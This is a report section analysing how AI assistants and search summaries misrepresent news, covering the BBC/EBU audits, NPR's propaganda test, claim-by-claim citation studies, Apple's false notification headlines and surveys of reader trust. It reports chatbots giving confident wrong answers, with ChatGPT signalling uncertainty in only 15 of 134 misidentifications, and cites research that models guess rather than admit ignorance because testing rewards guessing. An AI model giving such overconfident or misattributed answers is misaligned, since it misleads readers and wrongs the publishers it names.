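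When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Both of ChatGPT's counts appear in the source, but its answer would give readers almost the opposite of the finding. The EBU uses this as an example of missing context, though the answer is also inaccurate because it says all 219 events were analysed.

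Gemini's answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT included the claim that "critics, including SVT" thought Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported other people's criticism. The study presents this as a failure to separate opinion from fact. Such an error could harm a public broadcaster with a duty of impartiality more than a wrong date would.

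ChatGPT made a much subtler error in its answer about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a British court had quashed after he spent 38 years in prison. It said that Merseyside Police had reopened their investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited said that the new investigation had begun while the appeal was under way. The error made the police look slower to act than they were. The BBC journalist called the claim "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint. The answer does not count towards the 45% because Sullivan's case was one of the BBC's additional questions.

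### Whether the assistants had improved

Only the BBC took part in both rounds. Its journalists marked 237 answers in 2025, including answers to its additional questions. The EBU compares these with the 362 answers from December 2024.

| Share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy, all assistants | 31% | 25% |
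| Accuracy, Gemini | 46% | 25% |
| Sourcing, Copilot | 27% | 10% |
| Context, all assistants | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact, all assistants | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall of 14 percentage points is probably too large to be chance, since the margin of error is about 8 points if each answer is treated as independent. Accuracy problems fell by 6 points, which could be chance because the margin for that change is about 7 points. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. The clearest progress was in separating opinion from fact.

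Other changes between the rounds make the comparison less reliable. In 2024 the BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while in 2025 it tested free ones. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the progress. But the 2025 questions may have been easier, which would overstate it. Twenty-two broadcasters had to agree on them well in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants tend to handle badly. The 2025 set also included simple factual questions of the kind the BBC had tried to avoid in 2024.

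The assistants also became more willing to answer, refusing 13 of the BBC's questions in 2024 and only one in 2025. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 2024 refusals, mostly on questions that named prominent politicians. Neither round counted refusals as faults, so an assistant could improve its score by declining questions it was likely to get wrong. According to OpenAI research cited by the EBU, models seldom admit that they don't know something because training and testing reward a lucky guess but give no credit for "I don't know".

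### How much the design can support

The journalists marked answers based on their own employers' work. This is an advantage because whoever wrote an article is well placed to notice when a summary has changed its meaning. But their employers had a stake in the result. Both reports call for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and both suggest a role for regulators. The journalists also knew that a machine had written every answer, and they may have been stricter than a neutral panel, particularly on context and editorialisation, which are matters of judgement.

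The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue that journalists had marked to see whether the evidence supported it, and the central team then checked again. This probably removed some unfounded marks, but was less likely to catch faults that a journalist had missed.

The share of answers with a significant issue still ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, though they all used the same assistants and core questions. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would usually move a broadcaster's share no more than about 9 points from the average. The EBU mentions language, the availability of sources and differences in how journalists applied the scale as possible reasons for the variation.

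Language cannot explain all of the difference between broadcasters' results. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, asked its questions in English and found significant issues in 53% of answers, compared with the BBC's 37%. Some of that gap may come from the BBC's additional questions, but some probably reflects stricter marking by DW. In the 2024 audit, the BBC tested whether different journalists gave the same answer the same rating and found only moderate agreement.

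Bias against a particular company is less of a concern because the journalists didn't see the assistants' names in either round. Some might still have recognised Perplexity by its long lists of sources.

The EBU's choice of questions was also reasonably fair. The questions came from real searches, and the EBU did not choose them to trip up the assistants. It preferred stories that the most broadcasters had covered, so the assistants had plenty of material. But there were only 30 core questions, and at least four were about Trump. The failure rate varied so much by question that another 30 could have produced a noticeably different overall rate. Some of the questions, such as whether Orbán is a dictator, also have no simple correct answer.

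The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting is a bigger problem. Few people begin a question with "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU accepts that this wording may have led Gemini to attribute information to sources it did not link to. Gemini's 76% failure rate may therefore be much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants also lifted their blocks for the study. This gave the assistants good material to use, but also more chances to misrepresent it. With the blocks in place, fewer answers would misrepresent the BBC because fewer would use its work. In IPPR's test, for instance, neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC. But the answers might be less accurate overall if the assistants replaced BBC reports with weaker sources.

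Neither audit included human-written answers for comparison. If the journalists had marked short explainers by reporters on the same scale, without knowing who had written them, they would surely have found some missing context and a few mistakes. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations occasionally make such errors, but says they have procedures for correcting them. Naming a dead man as the current pope is a serious error with or without a human baseline. But without one, readers cannot tell from the 45% figure whether people who ask an AI assistant are worse informed than people who read a human summary or search for themselves.

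### Tests since 2025 and the companies' replies

The BBC and the EBU do not appear to have published a third round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe models from mid-2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Free ChatGPT users had already moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by the time the study came out. In February 2026, many of the six chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, although choosing an answer from a list is easier than writing one.

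NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the closest thing to a newer newsroom audit. NPR, the American public radio network, also took part in the EBU study. For this test it worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online and rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?"), and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

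In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR collected results from four search engines, three of which regularly produced AI summaries. An answer counted as a successful debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries on search pages met it less often, but still in most cases. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them.

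NPR also compared the AI answers with ordinary search results, a baseline that the BBC and EBU audits lacked. For this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, but the AI summaries failed more often. The chatbots' result is more impressive because the standard was generous to the search engines, whose results could pass with one sound link that the reader might never open.

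NPR's test was much narrower than the EBU's. It covered 15 propaganda stories, and NPR checked the main point of each answer but not every sentence, so it cannot show whether the EBU's 45% figure has fallen. NPR also tested AI Overviews, which the EBU had left out because Google often showed none for the EBU's questions in 2025. Google showed one for 27 of NPR's 30 questions.

It also found a case of misattribution. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, but NPR did not count the answer as a successful debunking.

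The BBC and EBU reports include no replies from the companies whose assistants they tested, but NPR published replies to its test. Google disagreed with the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. It also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and DuckDuckGo made similar criticisms. The objection that the questions were unrepresentative is fair for a test built around propaganda, but it would be weaker against the EBU's questions, which came from real searches.

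OpenAI pointed to its published rules for its models, under which they should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said it designs its assistant, Claude, to point out when claims are disputed, and Meta described protections at every stage of development. In these replies, the companies described their aims but did not say how often their assistants get the news wrong.

Microsoft said its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. After NPR shared the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said some of its answers had changed too. Such corrections help anyone who asks the same question, but they mean a future audit would need new questions to show whether the assistants have improved generally.

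## Academic audits of citations and claims in AI answers

Newsroom audits are limited to a few thousand answers because journalists have to read every one. Academics have mostly used software instead. A language model splits each answer into single statements and compares them with the pages it cites. This measures claim fidelity, meaning whether the cited pages support the answer's statements, but not whether those statements are true or whether the answer left out something important.

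### Checking AI Overviews claim by claim

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected trending US searches daily from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and entered them into Google from a browser with no history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews, which the researchers saved along with the text of the pages cited in them.

They then used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, to split the answers into 98,020 claims. A short answer about the 2026 NFL draft, for example, became 13 claims, including the host city and the start time of each round. The model compared each claim with every page cited in the same answer and gave the claim one of five labels.

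| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The study's main result is that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, which is the total for the last three labels. For 4.1% of claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other about it. For the other 7.0%, the text the researchers had retrieved didn't address the claim. According to one AI Overview, Artemis II, a crewed space mission, orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. According to another, tickets for the Coachella music festival were available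 on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned.

Two people checked the software's work at both stages. They read 100 answers and found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, so the audit left about one fact in six unchecked. They also reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They upheld all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted", so the model probably rarely labels a supported claim as unsupported.

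The number of unsupported claims the model missed is less certain. Both of its mistakes were too generous, and one was among the 20 "clear" verdicts. Twenty verdicts are too few to rule out that one in 20 of all the claims labelled "clear" lacks support. Because that label covers so many claims, this would raise the unsupported share from 11% to about 15%.

Other problems suggest the 11% is too high. The researchers did not collect pages from social and video platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, so a claim that came from one of those pages could be marked as unsupported. If those pages supported every claim marked as unsupported in the answers that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims had support because the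 forecasts had since changed.

More than half of the searches were about sports, and only 162 of the AI Overviews were about politics. Claims about politics were supported more often than average, at 93.7%, and health claims had the highest rate, at 94.8%.

### Why an unsupported claim may be true

An AI Overview can be right about something that its cited pages don't mention. Oumi, a company that makes claim-checking software, tested AI Overviews on a set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported on accuracy, while Oumi's own account was titled *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). The two headlines are compatible because, with Google's Gemini 3 model, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, or about 50 in every 100 answers if 90 are correct. The figure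 was 37% with the older Gemini 2, so the answers had become more accurate but harder to check.

An AI answer can also match a cited source and still be false. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. One of its cited sources was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, which said Paul had won.

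The most direct evidence that citation support and accuracy are separate comes from health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They used Oumi's software to check the answers' statements against the cited pages, and another model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers by criteria that physicians had written. Answers whose statements were better supported were no more accurate. Answers without citations scored 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39% for answers with citations. One possible reason is that Google's model answers mostly from its training and then finds pages to cite.

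Agnoli and colleagues found support for only 47% of the cited statements, or an estimated 57% after correcting for the software's strictness. Both figures are far below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues found for health claims. Agnoli and colleagues used much harder questions, averaging 44 words, while most trending searches are only a few words long. Xu and colleagues also had only 74 AI Overviews about health, and they counted a claim as supported if *any* page cited in the answer backed it up. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages that Google had attached to the particular statement, which is a harder test but closer to what a reader does when checking a citation. The two estimates of unsupported statements, 5% and 43%, are too far apart for either to be treated as a general error rate for AI Overviews.

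### From errors per claim to errors per answer

A small error rate per claim can become a large one per answer, because each answer makes many claims. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, it has an 89% chance of being supported. The chance that two claims are both supported is 0.89 × 0.89, or 79%, and the chance that all 13 are is 0.89 multiplied by itself 13 times, or 22%. The other 78% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. In general, if *p* is the error rate per claim and *n* is the number of claims, the share of answers with at least one error is

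1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per claim | Answers of 5 claims | Answers of 13 claims | Answers of 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 4.1% (contradicted or in conflict) | 19% | 42% | 65% |
| 11% (all unsupported claims) | 44% | 78% | 95% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all answers are the same length, which isn't quite true. In the data, 58% of answers had at least one unsupported claim, compared with the 78% the formula predicts. Errors tend to cluster, since one missing or outdated page can leave several claims unsupported, and 64 answers had no supported claims. Short answers also contain fewer claims that could be unsupported.

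The same AI Overviews can therefore be described as 89% reliable by claim or 42% reliable by answer. The remaining 11% is a share of claims, whereas the BBC/EBU study found a significant issue in 45% of answers, so comparing the two figures does not show that AI Overviews are four times as reliable as AI assistants.

The 58% and the 45% are both shares of answers, but they count different faults. The journalists looked for faults that could materially mislead a reader, whereas the claim audit would count the remark about Coachella tickets as unsupported even if AXS did sell them. The journalists also marked answers down for missing context, which a claim checker can't detect because it looks only at what the answer contains. In the health study, omissions accounted for 89% of the points that AI Overviews lost for accuracy, and wrong statements for 11%. The claim audit and the journalists'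 study also tested different products with different questions, almost a year apart.

### Whether AI Overviews cite worse sources than ordinary search

A faithful summary of a bad source is still a problem. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than appear in ordinary search results, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite.

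| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 11,372 from existing collections, two-thirds of them questions | 55,393 trending searches, 8% of them questions |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Location | Up to 243 countries | One location in the United States |
| Credibility scale | High or low | 0 to 1 |
| AI Overview sources with a rating | 19% | 60% |
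| Ordinary results with a rating | 21% | 49% |

Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and counted its "medium" sites as low. Xu and colleagues used PC1, a score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Xu and colleagues argue that broad categories hide differences between sources, such as a careful newspaper and a partisan one. The criticism is fair but probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because AI Overviews still scored higher when they repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting.

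The choice of which ordinary results to compare matters more. On average, AI Overview sources scored 0.73 and links on the first page scored 0.61. But Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links per page, and half of them led to social media and other platforms with little editorial control, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews. People mostly look at the top of the page, where the results were better. The first link scored 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the AI Overviews on the same searches. The first five links scored almost the same as AI Overviews, which were clearly ahead only when the comparison included links further down.

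Other studies also found small differences. Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five ordinary results for health questions were slightly better than AI Overviews on four of six quality criteria. Grossman and colleagues asked what members of the US Congress and their defeated opponents were known for. Of the sources with a rating, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. Someone who used to open one of the first few results would therefore have found sources about as good as those behind an AI Overview, or slightly better.

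For a publisher, which sites Google cites may matter more than their average quality. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 29.8% of the domains cited in an AI Overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, and 31.5% were among the top five results. The cited domains missing from the first page were slightly more credible than the rest. Even so, a newspaper that ranks highly in search can't assume that the AI Overview will cite it.

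Researchers also disagree about whether AI Overviews favour large sites. Aral and colleagues found that the Overviews link to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary search does, while Grossman and colleagues found that they link to them less often. The two teams used different popularity rankings and different searches.

### Asking the same question again

Google's ordinary results vary somewhat from one search to the next, but the sources in AI Overviews vary more. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location. They measured overlap as the number of pages on both lists divided by the total number of different pages across the two lists. The average overlap was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

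They then made trivial changes to 200 searches, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", writing "U.S." for "United States" or adding a question mark. They compared the lists of sources using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top. For AI Overviews, two identical searches scored 0.69, while a search and its edited version scored 0.49. The score for ordinary results fell less, from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's score hardly changed, but it was only 0.52 for identical searches. When the sources in AI Overviews differed more, so did the wording of the summaries.

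The differences grow with time. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated the same searches after two months, AI Overviews had 18% of their pages in common, compared with 45% for ordinary search. For trending searches that Xu and colleagues repeated on different days, AI Overviews overlapped by about 16%, and 0.24% of pairs cited exactly the same pages. Some of this change is desirable because a summary of a developing story should use new reports.

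AI assistants are also inconsistent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) puts the overlap in cited domains between repeated runs at roughly 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries in July 2026. Every prompt invited a list, such as one of products or warning signs. Two answers from the same assistant to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. Answers that shared more sources were only slightly more alike, so the choice of sources does not explain all of the variation.

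Asking each question once can still give a good average if an audit has enough questions, but the results are much less reliable for a single answer or publisher. When a newspaper complains about a false summary, Google may show a different one by the time anyone checks, and an outlet missing from one answer may appear in the next.

### The Tow Center's test of March 2025

Publishers also want credit for their own reporting. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave it to every tool, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned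 the original article in the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signaled uncertainty only 15 times and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free versions, but they also got more wrong because they declined less often.

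A licensing deal didn't guarantee correct credit. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. Blocking crawlers didn't prevent chatbots from using a publisher's articles either. Perplexity's free version recognised all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine blocked its crawlers. ChatGPT cited a USA Today article through a copy on Yahoo News, so USA Today, which had refused access, was still used as a source but got neither the link nor the credit.

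Aral and colleagues summarise this test as showing that AI search engines cite incorrect news sources 60% of the time. That summary is too broad, because few people ask a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the Tow Center says its design may not reflect typical use. The Tow Center also ran each query only once. The models are well over a year and a half old, so the error rates are of historical interest. The problem of syndicated copies doesn't depend on the model in the same way, since another site can still hold a copy of an article whose publisher blocks AI companies.

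### Which British outlets AI tools cite

In IPPR's count, which covered four AI tools, the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. IPPR ran the count in October and November 2025, using 100 news queries written by another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google showed AI Overviews for 61 of the queries. The results varied greatly between tools.

| | Outlet cited most | Share of the tool's news links | Share of answers citing the BBC |
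|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |

ChatGPT's most common news sources after the Guardian were Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. It cited the Telegraph in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Two of SPUR's founders were among its four most common news sources, while it rarely or never cited two others.

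Blocking AI crawlers had different effects for the BBC depending on the company. The BBC used robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may visit on a website, to refuse access to several AI companies. ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC, but Perplexity did. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, Perplexity said that it also works with outside crawlers and had since updated their contracts to require them to respect robots.txt. AI Overviews, which publishers could not yet opt out of separately, cited the BBC most of all.

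Grossman and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale with American searches. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, that appeared regularly in Google's results. All 21 blocked Gemini through the Google-Extended setting.

The IPPR figures are rough. The Guardian's 58% is based on 100 queries, so it has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the BBC's 52.5% comes from only 32 AI Overviews. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, notes that the AI tools relied on a few outlets far more heavily than people do when they find news in other ways. But he warns that this compares test prompts with older data, mostly from tracking real people. Real users' queries might lead to a different mix of outlets.

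Blocking AI crawlers may also make a site less visible in ordinary search. Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews. But after accounting for each site's popularity and subject, Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite sites that blocked it. This doesn't prove that Google penalises those sites, because publishers that block AI crawlers may differ in other ways, such as having more paywalls. The BBC, for example, refuses Gemini but is still the source Google uses most for news summaries.

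## False reports under publishers' names and whom readers blame

An error in an AI answer reduces readers' trust in a publisher only if the answer attributes something false to the publisher, readers find out that it is false, and they blame the publisher as well as the AI company. Readers who never learn of the mistake are misinformed but have no new reason to distrust the publisher. Journalists have documented many false statements under publishers' names, but there is much less evidence about how readers react to them.

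### Apple's false headlines

The best-known case dates from December 2024, the week Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its AI features, in Britain. One feature combined several iPhone notifications from an app into a short summary. A summary of BBC News notifications began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was under arrest for the murder of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of an American health insurer. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had published no article saying so. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which may have made the false one more believable.

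The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. A BBC spokesperson said that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. The article also described a similar alert from 21 November that appeared under the New York Times's name and included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not verify the screenshot of the alert, but if it is genuine, it shows how easily an accurate headline can become false when shortened.

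Users of the BBC Sport app received a false alert, which ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* quotes as "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the BBC's story was about a different player.

Apple first responded to the BBC's complaint in January 2025, promising a software update to make clearer that AI had produced the summaries. Critics said this did not go far enough. By then, journalists and social media users had also reported false summaries of headlines from the Washington Post and from Sky News, another of SPUR's founders. Apple then switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of its next iPhone software, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Apple called the suspension temporary and said summaries for other apps would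 appear in italics.

The Apple case is good evidence that an AI system can make a publisher appear to have reported something false. The alerts seemed to come from the BBC's app and were shown next to its logo. Only a small icon marked them as summaries, so readers had little reason to suspect Apple.

It is much weaker evidence that the BBC lost anyone's trust. Apple did not say how many complaints it had received, and the feature was optional and worked only on recent devices. People who learned of the mistake from news coverage also learned that it was Apple's. A professor of media policy told the BBC that the mistake "looks embarrassing" for the company. The BBC was more likely to lose the trust of people who saw only the alert and later found out that Mangione was unhurt.

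### Publishers' names in chatbots' answers

A publisher's name usually appears in a chatbot's answer as a citation, so readers can see that someone else's software wrote the text. But they may still get the wrong idea of what the publisher reported.

One such answer, from the BBC/EBU study of mid-2025, involved the Telegraph. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Gemini, when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, cited a satirical segment on Radio France as evidence but linked to a Telegraph video on YouTube. Anyone checking the answer was therefore sent to a newspaper unrelated to the segment.

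In this case, following the link would at least show that the citation was wrong. To check the false report that Meta AI attributed to Le Point in NPR's test, a reader would have had to search the magazine's site for an article that didn't exist. Most readers probably wouldn't do that, so they wouldn't discover the error or learn that the magazine wasn't to blame.

### How many people get news from AI

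The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report surveys people online in 48 countries and territories. In the 2026 edition, 10% said they used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% called AI their main source of news (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

Weekly use of chatbots for news was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. Chatbot errors therefore reach relatively few people, but those people include many of the keen readers that publishers most want to keep. In Britain, the most common use was to summarise news, and a chatbot can easily misstate what a publisher wrote when summarising.

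These figures cover only standalone chatbots, not the summaries on search pages, which probably reach many more people. By March 2026, Google had introduced AI Overviews in every country in the survey except France. In Scrunch's panel, they appeared on more than 40% of news searches by June.

A third of people who used chatbots for news said they had asked one whether a news source was reliable. This was especially common in places with little press freedom or low trust in news, such as Turkey and Hungary. A chatbot could therefore affect a publisher's reputation even if it never misreported a story.

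### Whether people check the source

Across the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about clicks, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. In Britain, the chatbot figure was 1%.

The figure for chatbots is low mostly because few people use them for news. Only 9% did in those 27 countries, so roughly four in ten of them (4 ÷ 9) said they always or often clicked through. That seems high compared with the 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions that led to an outside website in Shi and colleagues' browsing data, though those sessions weren't only about news. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click, or give the answer that makes them look good.

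Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say that they clicked links to verify the news or learn more about its source, and less likely to say that they wanted more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media). Some therefore visit publishers to check a story, and they may find that the publisher got it right and the chatbot got it wrong.

### How far people trust AI with the news

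Only 20% of respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. But 44% of people who used chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of people who didn't use them. So the people most likely to encounter an error are also the most inclined to believe it. The survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them, though the Reuters Institute thinks trust plays an important part in the decision to use them.

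In October 2025, alongside its study with the EBU, the BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in Britain about AI assistants and news. Accounts of the survey differ on how many people trusted AI summaries. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reported that "over a third" of adults trusted AI assistants to summarise news accurately. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 42% *completely* trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Both said that the share was nearly half among people under 35.

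Both figures are well above the Reuters Institute's 20%, but that is a global figure for "news from AI chatbots". People may trust an AI system more readily to shorten a text than to tell them the news. If so, they may not realise how often a summary changes the meaning of the original.

### Whom people say they would blame

The BBC also asked who should be responsible for the quality of AI answers. Ponsford gives these results:

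| Opinion | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate and of good quality | 36% |
| The government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when AI summarisation caused the error | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |

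The BBC concluded that when an AI assistant gets a story wrong, people may lose confidence in both the assistant and the news outlet it names. The survey gives this some support, since between a quarter and a third of people hold a publisher at least partly responsible for an AI assistant's mistake.

The gap between 23% and 35% suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers. People tend to agree with survey statements, and the BBC described the 35% as those who "instinctively agree". Some respondents may also have taken "AI-generated news" to mean articles that a newspaper had produced with AI and published itself, for which it would be responsible. The 23% is probably the better guide because it comes from a statement that explicitly mentions AI summaries.

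Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a survey of 2,000 British adults aged 16 to 75 in April and May 2025, is similarly ambiguous. It reports that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still held media brands directly responsible. The survey was largely about media companies' own use of AI, so it doesn't show that people would blame the BBC for an answer written by ChatGPT.

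Holding a publisher responsible is also different from trusting it less. Someone might think the BBC should do more to stop AI companies misusing its name, and still believe everything on its website. Someone else might tell a pollster that Google is to blame, but trust the BBC less months later because they remember only that it got something wrong.

The survey may understate the problem for cases like Apple's, because its respondents knew that the error came from an AI summary. Someone who saw the Mangione alert on a locked phone might not have known that, and would naturally have blamed the BBC.

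### Whether trust in publishers has fallen

Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, said in its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that the failings of AI assistants were systemic and "we believe this endangers public trust". The study did not test that belief, because journalists marked the assistants' answers and nobody measured how readers reacted to them.

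In the 2026 survey, 30% of people in Britain said they trusted most news most of the time, down five percentage points from 2025. But the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026) reports that trust in individual news brands hardly changed, and suggests that other factors caused the overall fall. The BBC and the Financial Times remained among the most trusted brands. If AI errors were damaging the publishers they named, trust in those publishers should have fallen.

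That doesn't rule out a small effect, because the Reuters Institute does not treat a change of two percentage points or less as statistically significant. If a false alert reached one British adult in 20, and a fifth of them stopped trusting the BBC as a result, trust in the BBC would fall by one percentage point. That would be hundreds of thousands of people, but the survey could not reliably detect the change.

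One of the BBC's own mistakes suggests that these ratings are hard to change. In November 2025, the Telegraph obtained a leaked memo about a BBC documentary that had edited a Donald Trump speech in a way the BBC admitted was misleading. The director-general and the head of BBC News resigned, and Trump sued for $10 billion. Yet the BBC was still among Britain's most trusted news brands in the 2026 survey. A false summary written by another company's software would presumably do less damage, unless such errors became very common.

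In the United States, trust in BBC News fell five points between 2025 and 2026, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026). But trust in USA Today and the Washington Post fell by the same amount, and trust in CBS News and Fox News fell ten points each. The BBC's decline looks like part of a general one, and the dispute with Trump is at least as plausible a cause as AI errors.

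An experiment could separate these causes, but nobody appears to have published one that tests whether an error in an AI answer lowers trust in the outlet it names. The founders' worry about trust therefore rests on incidents and opinion polls. The closest research is a survey experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. It found that labelling a news article as AI-generated made readers think it less accurate, which suggests that people are more sceptical of text they know a machine wrote. Clearly labelling an AI summary might therefore protect the publisher it cites, or it might make the publisher's reporting look less reliable too.

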